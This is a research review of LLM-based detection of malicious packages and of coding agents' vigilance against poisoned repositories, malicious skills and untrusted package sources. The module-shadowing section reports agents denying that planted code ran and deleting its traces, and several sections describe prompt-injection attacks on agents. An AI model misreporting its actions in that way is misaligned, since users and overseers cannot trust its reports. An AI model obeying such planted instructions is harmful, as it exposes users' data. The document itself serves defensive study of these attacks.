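The full collection has 10 harmless packages for every malicious one, while PyPI has an estimated 73. The table shows the results at both ratios for a judge with a recall of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05.

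| | 10 harmless per malicious | 73 harmless per malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless packages | 10,000 | 73,000 |
| Malicious packages flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless packages flagged | 500 | 3,650 |
| Precision | 66% | 21% |

At PyPI's estimated ratio of 73 harmless packages to each malicious one, about four out of five of this judge's alarms are false. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, equals recall ÷ (recall + false alarm rate × number of harmless packages per malicious one). A judge with this recall would need a false alarm rate of about 0.14%, or one harmless package in 700, for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct at that ratio. GPT-4.1's rate in the larger test was about 5%, more than 30 times that.

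The ratio of harmless to malicious packages depends on where the packages come from. Ryan and colleagues calculated it by dividing the total number of packages on PyPI by the number in a public collection of known malware. New uploads are more likely to be malicious. When Guo and colleagues ran their detector on 8,249 new PyPI packages in 2024, the registry confirmed 219 as malicious, about one for every 37 others. An agent that mostly installs well-known packages will encounter malware much less often than either ratio implies, so a larger share of its alarms will be false.

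Large packages also raise the risk of false alarms when a judge checks them in pieces. Many detectors flag a package if any file or fragment in it looks malicious. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless files and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of flagging a harmless package of 50 files. Independence is a simplification, since files in the same package resemble one another, but the example shows why results on single short files are a poor guide to performance on a whole project.

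### Programs without source code

Some software is available only as machine code, with no source code to read. Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype, judges such files by reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine code. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, from August 2025, describes the procedure. Conventional tools first identify the file's type and structure and reconstruct the order in which its parts can run. A language model then examines the program function by function and can use other tools, such as decompilers, which turn machine code back into something resembling source code. The system records each finding in a chain of evidence, and a separate check compares the claims in the system's report with that chain. In one case, this check caught an unsupported claim that a function was there to resist analysis.

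Microsoft first tested Project Ire on Windows drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. Precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify and that were waiting for human experts to review them. Precision was 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26, so Project Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware.

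The precision figures depend heavily on the mix of files. Microsoft also reports false alarm rates of 2% on the drivers and 4% on the hard files. Together, these figures imply that slightly more than half of the files in each test were malicious, which may well be the normal mix in a queue of files awaiting expert review. With 73 harmless files for every malicious one, the detection and false alarm rates from the hard files would give a precision of about 8%.

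Recall was low partly because Microsoft chose files that remained after its other tools had dealt with the easier ones. An agent may be in a similar position. Registries and security firms scan packages and remove much of the obvious malware, so the malware an agent encounters is more likely to be what they missed. On the project's current page, *Project Ire*, Microsoft still cites the driver figures and says it will ship the system inside its Defender organization as Binary Analyzer, to detect threats and classify software.

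### Cutting the input down to the suspicious parts

One way to help a model is to show it less code. In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) did this with a four-step procedure that uses taint tracking, which follows data from where a program obtains it to where it could do harm.

1. The researchers list 256 JavaScript functions that attacks commonly use. Some supply data, for example by reading a machine's settings. Others act on data, for example by running it as a command, and some can do both.
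2. A program analysis tool called Joern looks for paths along which data flows from a supplying function to an acting one. It keeps the lines on each path, called a slice, and discards the rest.
3. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, reads each slice separately and gives it a score for malice between 0 and 1.
4. The package receives the score of its worst slice and counts as malicious if that score is at least 0.8.

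Slicing cut the average input from about 163,000 tokens to 403. On the 2,537 packages the method could handle, accuracy was 87.04%, compared with 75.41% when the researchers split the full code into pieces of 500 tokens. Slicing also raised recall from 56% to 73% and precision from 87% to 96%. Both accuracy figures look too high, since the precision and recall imply about 83% with slicing and 70% without it on that mix of packages, but the advantage of slicing is about as large either way.

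Shorter input was only part of the reason. The researchers also tried slices that followed the order of the program's steps but not its data. These were about as short, but accuracy was only 75.65%. Following the data evidently picks out lines that matter for the verdict. This method kept 74% of the lines that used a listed function in malicious packages and 9% of those in harmless ones.

The method fails when it can't find a path. Of the 2,600 malicious packages that reached the slicing stage, 44% produced no slice, and Nguyen and colleagues left them out of the results. Many of these packages build or decode part of their code only while running, so the method can't trace it. Some ordinary features of JavaScript also prevent tracing. If all the packages without a slice counted as misses, recall would be about 41%. The method is therefore weakest on the obfuscated packages where a model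 most needs help, and a package that produces no slice should not be treated as harmless.

Researchers at the security company Socket and the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed the tool CASHEWS for JavaScript files that are too large or too heavily obfuscated for a model to read (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026). The tool first reverses common kinds of encoding, repeating the process because one layer can conceal another. It then separates the modules that developers have bundled into one file and extracts any code stored as text. Next it slices the code, keeping only the statements that could affect a security-sensitive operation. Finally it shortens long names and long stretches of data, which use up tokens but give the model little information.

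In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 downloads a week, and stored their code as a list of over 1.3 million numbers in a 4.5-megabyte file. Scanners often skip files of that size.

Earlier tests of obfuscation mostly avoided very large files. CASHEWS tested scanners using GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens. Without preprocessing, the scanners analysed between 69.1% and 85.7% of the files, depending on the scanner and the model. With preprocessing, they analysed at least 98.8%. The miss rate fell by up to 18.6 percentage points, and the analysis cost 34.6% less overall. Preprocessing took a median of 30 seconds, which is tolerable before an installation but slow before every command.

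CASHEWS can reverse only the kinds of obfuscation its developers have built decoders for, and it doesn't handle harmful code in compiled files. Some of the decoding requires running a small part of the untrusted program in a sandbox, so the tool doesn't rely purely on reading code before any of it runs.

### Giving the model known cases to compare

A model that sees only the suspicious lines may still misjudge them, because harmless and malicious programs often perform the same operations. Guo and colleagues compare two real packages that both encode data as text and then make a web request. The harmless one encodes an image fetched from a server on the user's own machine. The malicious one encodes a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sends it to an outside address. Three conventional scanners flagged both packages.

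The detector PyGuard draws on differences between what malicious and harmless code do. Its developers gathered malicious code, along with harmless code that older scanners had wrongly flagged, and had a language model describe each piece as a sequence of actions. They then searched for sequences that separated the two groups. The resulting knowledge base has 304 patterns: 192 found only in harmless code, 86 only in malicious code and 26 in both.

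PyGuard describes a new package in the same way. If it finds a pattern known only from malicious code, it flags the package immediately. If the match is ambiguous or there is none, it retrieves similar malicious and harmless cases and prompts the model to compare them with the new code. The prompt might include whether the program is encoding a system file or a document the user supplied.

PyGuard gives GPT-4.1 a knowledge base, so comparing it with GPT-4.1 alone isolates the knowledge base's effect. The knowledge base cut false alarms on ordinary packages from 115 to 2. It helped even more on 2,069 packages that the researchers had obfuscated with a public tool, which renamed identifiers, encoded text and reordered steps. GPT-4.1 alone classified 68.58% of these correctly, and PyGuard 98.28%.

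Nearly all of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. Without the knowledge base, GPT-4.1 flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages and missed only 13 of the 1,050 malicious ones. With it, GPT-4.1 flagged 25 harmless packages and missed 10 malicious ones. Böke and Torka saw similarly indiscriminate flagging in their test of obfuscated vulnerabilities. PyGuard handles obfuscation better because changing the names in a program doesn't change the order in which it has to perform its actions.

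PyGuard's 99.50% accuracy on ordinary packages probably overstates its accuracy on new attacks. Attackers often publish the same code in many packages, and the 8,543 malicious packages in the development set yielded only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. The researchers split their collection into development and test sets by package rather than by distinct code, so some test packages probably contained code that the knowledge base already covered. On the newer packages, PyGuard's recall was 94%, still well above the 79% of GPT-4.1 alone.

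PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in the main test, all of which kept their harmful code outside the Python files it analyzed. Eight imported another package that contained the code, six installed it from a remote location while running, and five stored it in non-Python files. Analyzing the Python files better would not have revealed the harmful code, though it might have raised doubts about where the rest of the code was coming from.

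In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, an overlapping group of researchers (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) built IntelGuard, a detector that draws on human experts' knowledge. They collected 8,024 web pages from security firms and other sources about malicious packages, and kept the 4,420 that explained the harmful code in detail. A language model extracted the code from these pages, along with the expert's reasons for calling it malicious. To check a package, IntelGuard extracts the code around its sensitive operations, retrieves similar cases and asks a model whether the experts' reasoning applies.

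The reports also give some idea of how experts judge intent. In 58% of the 7,889 pieces of reasoning analysed, the expert pointed to behaviour that contradicted the package's purpose, such as a charting library that gave an outsider control of the machine. Another 23% concerned an action in the wrong setting, such as an installation script that downloaded a program. These are judgements about context, where Ryan and colleagues found models weakest. IntelGuard gives the model examples of how to make them.

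IntelGuard was right on 99% of 2,000 ordinary PyPI packages and 96.5% of 2,060 obfuscated ones. The researchers report 52.82% on the obfuscated packages for GPT-4o-mini without the knowledge base. IntelGuard ran on the newer GPT-4.1-mini, so the difference can't all be due to the added knowledge. GPT-4o-mini missed 85% of the obfuscated malware, while GPT-4o, also without the knowledge base, wrongly flagged 62% of the obfuscated harmless packages.

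The knowledge base also has weaknesses. Many reports show code only as screenshots, and the software that converted them to text was 87% accurate. Human experts checked 300 of the extracted entries, and a language model vetted the rest. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that instructions planted in a package could still mislead the model that judges it.

### Dividing the work among several agents

Slices and known cases don't help if the harmful part is encrypted or sits on a remote server. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) gives models tools to decrypt or download it. A supervisor model plans the investigation and assigns tasks to two others. One decodes and decrypts text and can run fragments of code in a sandbox. The other downloads files from addresses in the code and looks up their reputation. The supervisor revises its plan as results arrive. For example, if a decrypted string contains a web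 address, the supervisor can send it to the model that downloads files.

CHASE deals with the failure on encrypted addresses that Morales and colleagues found by having an ordinary program do the decryption, so the model only has to recognise that decryption is needed. According to Toda and Mori, about 40% of malicious packages use the encryption format that this program handles.

CHASE uses small open models, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervising 8-billion-parameter ones. On the first attempt, it caught 492 of 500 malicious PyPI packages and ran out of time on the other 8, a recall of 98.4%. It finished 2,475 of 2,500 harmless packages and wrongly flagged 2 of those, or 0.08%. When the larger model worked alone with all the tools, it lost track of its plan and took unplanned actions, though the researchers illustrate this with only three packages.

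The malicious packages came from a public collection of known malware, and CHASE could search the web and consult VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security vendors. In the example that Toda and Mori describe in detail, seven vendors had already flagged the address in the package. CHASE may therefore have found some of its answers in other people's reports. The test doesn't show how well it would do on a package too new to have any.

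CHASE is also slow, with a median analysis time of four and a half minutes, and it doesn't read the whole package. It reads only the installation script, the file that runs when a program loads the package, and the files that this one imports. An earlier study that Toda and Mori cite found that 87.6% of malicious packages start their attack during installation or loading, so CHASE could overlook some of the rest. Both false alarms came from confusing insecure code with malicious code. One package read its version number by executing another file, which is poor practice but harmless.

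The next table applies the earlier precision formula to the published error rates. The test sets differ too much to rank the systems.

| System and test set | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision with 73 harmless per malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Ire, hard files | 26% | 4% | 8% |
| Taint slicing, packages with a slice | 73% | 3.8% | 21% |
| PyGuard, ordinary packages | 99% | 0.08% | 94% |
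| PyGuard, obfuscated packages | 99% | 2.5% | 36% |
| IntelGuard, ordinary packages | 98.5% | 0.5% | 73% |
| IntelGuard, obfuscated packages | 97% | 4.3% | 24% |
| CHASE | 98.4% | 0.08% | 94% |

PyGuard and CHASE look good enough on ordinary packages for an agent to take their alarms seriously. But each result rests on only two false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could be 0.3%, in which case precision would be about 82%. On obfuscated packages, most alarms would be false, even for detectors that catch nearly all the malware. The rows for obfuscated packages describe a registry in which every harmless package is obfuscated, so they are a worst case for PyPI. They are more relevant to npm, where bundled and shortened code is common.

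### Screening skills before installation

A skill poses a different problem because much of it is plain language. A harmful skill can contain no code and just tell the agent to read a private key and send it somewhere. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that examines skills before they reach the agent. It cites a February 2026 report of 1,184 malicious packages in one skill registry, about 20% of its listings. If the report is right, malware is far more common in that registry than on PyPI.

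SkillGate first searches the skill's text for 530 patterns, such as references to files that hold passwords. If nothing matches, it allows the skill without calling a model. Otherwise, it extracts each match with 500 characters on either side and sends up to 20 of these excerpts to GPT-5.4-mini. The model outputs a label (safe, suspicious or malicious) and a confidence level. Based on this output, SkillGate blocks the skill, holds it for human review, issues a warning or allows it.

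The test used 1,650 skills, of which 9.1% were malicious. SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Two existing scanners flagged 50.4% and 17.4% of the harmless skills. SkillGate took only 0.8 seconds per skill on average, because two-thirds of the files matched no pattern and never went to the model.

The main weakness of this method is that the model reads only excerpts selected by a pattern search. If the search misses a file, the model never sees it and can't correct the error. When the search does find a match, the excerpts may leave out the part of the skill that explains what a command is for. Most of the false alarms came from encoded text in documentation, where the excerpt gave no clear sign that the text was harmless.

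SkillGate still let through nearly a quarter of the malicious skills, even though the attacks in the test were not designed to get past it. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the filter is in use and hasn't seen its patterns. But they published all 530 patterns with the software, so a real attacker could read them.

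## Whether agents notice hostile code while they work

Unlike a malware classifier, which receives code along with a question about it, a coding agent receives a task. When the agent opens a test file to find out why a test fails, nobody has asked it whether the file is malicious, and almost everything it looks for concerns the failing test. It may also run the file before reading it.

How well a model classifies code when asked is a poor guide to what it will catch in the middle of a job. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set up a project whose instructions led to an untrusted package server, and it installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When they then casually asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, it identified the package as a threat all ten times. The review was an easier test because the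 request hinted that something might be wrong and the package was already on the disk. But the model could have downloaded the package and read it before installing it, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same study before refusing to continue.

### Dangerous code that the user asks for

In early tests of agents' caution, the user asked for the dangerous code outright. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 agents with 4,050 requests to run risky code, covering 25 situations. Some involved operations that could do immediate damage, such as deleting the file that lists a machine's user accounts. Others involved flawed programs, such as one that generates predictable random numbers for use in encryption. The requests presented each operation both as code and as a description in ordinary language, which left the agent to write the code itself. A script then used the agent's answer, the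 program's output and the state of the sandbox to decide whether the agent had refused, tried and failed, or caused the harmful effect.

The agents refused risky operations on files and the operating system more often than they refused buggy code. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were somewhat alert to sensitive file names and drastic commands. That alertness may have depended heavily on wording. An agent running GPT-4 refused fairly often to visit risky websites whose addresses contained words such as "dangerous" and "malicious", but it refused less often when the researchers used addresses made of random characters.

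The low refusal rate for buggy code isn't clearly a fault. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program that lists the same entry twice in a table. Whoever wrote it meant no harm, the user has authorised it, and running it once does little damage. A warning would serve the user better than a refusal, but warnings were not among the three outcomes the researchers recorded.

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, February 2026) turned the 25 situations into attacks. The harmful instruction came through the user's message, a tool's output, a false conversation history or an altered system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). The researchers ran 57,000 tests on six models, the newest of which was GPT-5-mini. They gave each situation a security score, equal to the refusal rate minus the attack success rate.

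Only explicit threats, such as openly destructive system commands, scored above zero. Implicit threats scored far lower. These included weak encryption, which takes some security knowledge to recognise, and reading sensitive files, which can be ordinary work or theft. Among file operations, agents tended to block deletion but allow data to leave.

The gap between explicit and implicit threats is plausible, but the security score is a rough measure of what an agent notices. Ba and colleagues grouped the situations by score and then explained the groups by how obvious the code's purpose was, so they fitted the explanation to the results. The score also improves when an agent tries an attack and fails, even if it noticed nothing wrong, and RedCode had already reported that attacks on the operating system are harder to carry out.

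GPT-5-mini refused 22.5% of the attacks that used ordinary language, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4o, yet 48% of the attacks on GPT-5-mini still succeeded. Ba and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the harmful change took place, even if the agent had refused in words. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) calls this mismatch the language-execution security gap.

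In nearly all of these tests, someone had told the agent to carry out the harmful operation. Hostile code in a repository comes with no such instruction, and the agent can run it while doing what the user wants.

### Poisoned repositories

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested that case in *Beyond the Payload*, using a benchmark of poisoned repositories called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). The planted code is a simple, well-known, unobfuscated command that sends out a system file, so a model that examined it should have had little trouble telling what it did.

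In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 could run any command without approval. The researchers combined four tasks, four wordings of the request, three sets of standing instructions, 20 repositories and two placements of the hostile code, for a total of 1,920 runs, or about 480 per task.

| What the user asked for | Where the hostile code started | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
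| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe running tests as a silent attack surface because the attack succeeded in almost half of the runs and the agent raised an alert in fewer than one in ten. Agents fixing bugs or adding features raised even fewer alerts but also leaked the file much less often.

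The researchers' figures for the runs without added instructions imply that the agent read the poisoned file in about 88% of the 320 bug and feature runs. It raised an alert in 4 of the 320. Vigilance therefore explains almost none of the low attack success rate on these tasks. The attack mostly failed because the agent had no reason to run the file.

When the user asks the agent to run the tests, it has to run the hostile code. Without added instructions, the agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of test runs and 86.4% of setup runs, so failure to open the file explains only part of the problem. Among runs in which the agent had read the file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of setup runs, and the agent raised an alert in 11.3% of test runs and 35.7% of setup runs. Every alert on these two tasks came from a run in which the agent had read the file.

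Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's purpose. They compare two runs on axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests. When the user asked for a setup, the agent read the configuration file as something to check. It noticed a suspicious command that would run before installation and warned the user first. When the user asked for the tests, the agent treated the poisoned test file as something to use, and kept fixing problems and rerunning the tests. The wording of the request may have encouraged this, because telling the agent to run the tests and "make sure they pass" gave it a clear goal and a reason to run the same file repeatedly.

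This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison with setup can't establish it, because the two tasks had different poisoned files. Installation scripts are a better-known place for malware than test files, so an agent may be more suspicious of them whatever its task. A fairer comparison uses the three tasks that share the poisoned test file. Among these, the task clearly matters, since agents raised alerts in 9.4% of runs where the task was to run the tests and in fewer than 2% of the others. Running the tests may have led to more alerts than fixing a bug because the agent sometimes saw signs of what the code had done, but it also made a leak far more likely.

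### Security rules and the wording of the request

Zhu and colleagues found that security rules led Codex to raise more alerts but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. They gave Codex no added instructions in a third of the runs, ordinary productivity skills in another third, and the same skills plus security rules in the rest. The rules included a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to confirm before making network requests. Adding them to the skills raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate went from 25.5% to 22.3%, a change small enough to be chance, and it was 22.6% with no added instructions.

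The researchers' explanation is that the alert often comes while the hostile code is running or after it has run. An agent may run the tests, look into a strange error, and find and report the planted command only after the file has left the machine. The researchers give no figures for how often alerts came late. The rules may also have been a poor fit for the experiment, since asking for confirmation does little when the agent has permission to do everything and no user is there to reply.

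The measured effect of the rules varied by task. During setup, the rules raised alerts from about 31% to 42.5% and lowered attack success from about 26% to 19%. On bug fixes, attack success rose from about 10% to 12%. Each figure comes from roughly 160 runs, so the changes are uncertain. If they are real, they would fit the idea that a rule helps most when the agent is already inspecting what it is about to run.

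The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% with the standard wording to 20.5%, and Zhu and colleagues give two contradictory explanations. In their main results, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and find the poisoned files. In their case study, they conclude that the agent does less. In one run with the standard wording, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands, which reached the poisoned tests. With the short wording, it made 37 calls, ran two test commands and stopped before reaching them.

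The other results favour the second explanation. If the agent had explored more, it should have read the poisoned file more often and raised more alerts, but both rates fell slightly. Task completion also fell, from 62.3% to 54.7%. A user who writes vaguer requests would probably get less work done and no better judgement from the agent. The researchers chose the three unusual styles from a set of 15 because those three had differed most from the standard wording in a preliminary test, so the effect may also be smaller than it looks.

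### Other models and harnesses

Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs without added instructions on three other combinations of model and harness. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that can use models from different companies.

| Agent and model | Attack success, tests | Alerts, tests | Attack success, setup | Alerts, setup | Attack success, all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 8.2% | 29.6% | 30.9% | 22.6% |
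| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 10.6% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 21.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 7.6% | 20.1% | 6.6% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous task for all four. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5 made almost no difference overall. Moving GPT-5.4 from Codex to OpenCode cut attack success by about two-thirds, but the agent raised fewer alerts there, so better detection can't explain the drop. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks (20.6%, compared with 36.8% for Codex), and an agent that gets less done has fewer chances to run a poisoned file.

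The low rates for Claude Code are harder to interpret. The researchers' inventory of runs lists no completed tasks for it in 610 attempts. That is hard to believe of a widely used product and suggests a fault in the test or the scoring. The same inventory gives the 36.8% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, while another of the researchers' tables puts completion in those runs at 64.3%. Until somebody resolves these discrepancies, the figures for Claude Code are weak evidence that it is more careful.

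### Suspicious names and untrusted sources

A project with no hostile code can still endanger an agent if its setup instructions lead to a bad package. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of model and harness on such projects. They gave each agent a plain request to read the project files, install what the project needed and check that it worked. They counted a run as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything.

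The agents were much better at spotting suspicious package names than untrusted sources. They caught 989 of 1,080 packages with a suspicious name (92%), but caught an untrusted source, such as a package server that the attacker controlled, in only 127 of 360 runs (35%).

| Harness and model | Suspicious names caught (of 120) | Untrusted sources caught (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 120 | 40 |
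| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 16 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 106 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 120 | 24 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 115 | 20 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 119 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 119 | 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 120 | 4 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 74 | 2 |

The contrast is clearest for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which caught 119 of 120 names but 1 of 40 sources. Cursor with automatic model selection did worst on names but still caught most of them.

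Bagmar and Saraf suggest that training data accounts for the difference. Misspelled package names appear often in security advisories, whereas extra package servers appear mostly in legitimate instructions. The test projects may also have helped agents notice misspelled names, because each contained a program that imported the package, which could give the agent something to compare the name with. A project contains nothing similar that shows who runs a server.

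An untrusted source is also weaker evidence of an attack than a misspelled name. Many companies keep their own package servers, and a user who asks an agent to follow a project's instructions has arguably authorised the servers those instructions list. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that an agent could reasonably assume that a server on the user's own machine is a development copy. The agents they tested gave no needless warnings on harmless control projects, but there were too few of these projects to estimate how often a more suspicious agent would interfere with legitimate work.

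The harness affected the results as much as the model did. With one untrusted server, Opus 4.8 caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 on the same project in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. With a different server, Sonnet 4.6 caught the problem in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to security guidance in Copilot's system prompt. But they ran every agent without a person present to use the pause, and the two products differ in many other ways, so the experiment establishes that the harness matters but not which part of it is responsible.

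Specific instructions helped here more than the security rules did in the poisoned repositories. Three models in Codex caught none of 15 cases in which a project file listed an untrusted package source. When instructed to check package sources before installing, they caught 14. With the same instruction, they still installed packages pinned to a version with a publicly known vulnerability every time. When instructed to check versions, Sonnet 4.6 caught such a package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The models apparently knew enough to catch each kind of danger but applied that knowledge only to the kind named in the prompt, and a user can't list every kind in advance.

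### From seeing a danger to stopping in time

Agents installed a package with a suspicious name in 91 runs and flagged the name afterwards in 68 of them. Bagmar and Saraf count those 68 as misses because installing a package can run its code immediately, so the warnings would have come too late if the package had been a real attacker's. The delay matters less when a package is vulnerable rather than malicious, because the user has time to replace it before somebody exploits the flaw. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code installed a vulnerable version in all 30 runs and pointed out the vulnerability afterwards in 28.

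Agents also repeat flaws they can recognise. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on C and C++ projects and found that every one copied insecure patterns from the existing code into its own. The agents often identified the resulting defects in a later review. They attributed 76.5% of their insecure choices to following the surrounding code.

An agent can also avoid an attack without noticing it. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examines skills that tell the agent to run a harmful preparatory step. Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, did not carry out the step in 732 runs, 26% of the total. It recognised an attack in only 13% of those 732 runs, or about 3% of all runs. In just over half of the 732, it never mentioned the step and may have overlooked it. In another 10%, it declined because the step had nothing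 to do with the web app the user wanted. That reason is sound even though it involves no judgement about malice, because it depends on whether the user authorised the step.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents from when they saw a planted file to when it ran. The file had the same name as one of Python's standard modules, so Python could load it instead of the real module during an ordinary data-processing task. The researchers ran six trials with each of 15 models and recorded, from outside the agent's environment, changes to the files.

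The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. In 80 trials, the agent inspected the file before the code could run, but the code still ran in 59 of them. Reading the file showed what the code did, but the agent also had to work out that its own next command might load it. Agents explicitly recognised this in 29 trials. The code ran in 10 of those, compared with 52 of the other 61.

Whether a trial was safe depended on what the agent did after recognising the danger. In 16 of the 29 trials, the agent took a step that fully protected it, such as keeping the project folder out of the places where Python looks for modules, and the hostile code never ran. In the other 13, the agent protected only some of its commands or none, and the code ran in 10 of those trials. An agent could identify the problem correctly, run one command safely and then leave out the precaution on the next.

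The planted code only wrote a marker file, so some agents may have read it, judged it harmless and run it anyway. That would be a defensible judgement, so the 62 trials are weaker evidence of failure than they would be if the code had stolen data. Newer models may also do better. GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the 15 models that never ran the code, though six trials are too few to show how reliable it is.

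A late warning can still limit the damage, because a user who learns of a theft can replace the stolen passwords. Yang and colleagues found that in 49 of the 62 trials in which the code ran, the agent did not mention the security problem in its final report. In three trials, the agent denied that the code had run, including one in which outside records showed 19 executions. In 10 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker file, so a user who checked the folder afterwards might have found no trace.

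Agents make similar omissions in ordinary coding work. According to *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), an agent may leave a problem in its run out of its routine reports even if it can answer questions about it, so users may not know to ask.

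## How models judge code they have written themselves

Coding agents write much of the code they run, so a natural safeguard is to have the agent check its code before running it. This takes little extra work because the model has already read the task and the relevant files, but it is only useful if the model judges its own code the same way it would judge code written by others.

Models can find many of the flaws in their own code when asked to look. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this on 89 model-written programs that Z3, a tool for proving logical statements, had shown to be vulnerable. The researchers asked the model that wrote each program for a security review of it. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable, so they apparently knew about most of these flaws but had not applied that knowledge while writing. Every program was vulnerable, so the test gives no false alarm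 rate. The request also told the models what to look for, much as Bagmar and Saraf's request for a security review did.

When an agent checks its code in the middle of a task, the code is already part of the agent's side of the conversation, where it follows from the user's request.

### One action in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether that position affects the verdict. They had models rate the same action in three arrangements, where a turn means a single message from the user or the model:

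- Fresh context: the action appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, and the model rates it.
- Same turn: the user asks for the action and a rating together, and the model produces both in one reply.
- Next turn: the action stands in the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action as safer or more correct when the action appears in its own reply than when the same action appears in a user's message. The action's quality therefore can't explain the difference in ratings.

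Two of the main datasets involve code, and both use SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. For the first, the researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve. A model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the program) and rated its correctness out of 10. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see whether the patch worked.

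For the second, the researchers planted comments in the project, disguised as notes from its maintainers, to push the model towards insecure code. They kept only the patches in which this prompt injection had succeeded. The model then rated the patch's security risk or recommended whether to approve it. This is close to the case where self-assessment matters most, in which an agent has to notice that code it wrote serves somebody other than the user.

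The other two main datasets involve tools. One has 200 written scenarios in which an assistant handles items such as scam emails, malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications. The researchers labelled the risk in these scenarios. In the other dataset, a model manages a company's email under the threat of being replaced and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also ran simpler tests with essays and multiple-choice questions.

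The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ranged from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open Gemma 3 27B to Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The paper gives the total as ten but lists eleven. All date from 2025 or earlier.

### How the ratings changed

On the correctness task, the model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones less well when the patch was in its own reply. AUROC here is the share of pairs, each with one working and one failing patch, that the judge ranks correctly.

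| Where the model's own patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 8 |

AUROC fell because the model's ratings of its own failing patches rose towards those of its working patches, which changed much less. If the model had added a point to everything it wrote, the order of the patches would have stayed the same and AUROC wouldn't have fallen.

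The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. Its text gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the caption of the plot it cites describes GPT-5 rating its own code, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code for comparison. The caption is more specific, so the figures in the table probably belong to GPT-5. Either way, they describe one model on one task and aren't an average over all the models.

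The fresh-context score is also surprisingly high, since it means a model could almost always tell which of two patches worked by reading them, without running any tests. A reader of the online summary of *Self-Attribution Bias* pointed out that nearly all the judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which would be odd if the judges were this accurate. The drop in score between positions is therefore more informative than the scores.

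On the patches that had followed a prompt injection, the bias made approval five times as likely in one setting. All of these patches were insecure, so every approval was a miss. The ratio doesn't show how common approval was, since a fivefold increase could take the miss rate from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. Because the dataset had no safe patches, the test also can't show whether the reviewer in a fresh context was better at telling safe code from unsafe code or just stricter.

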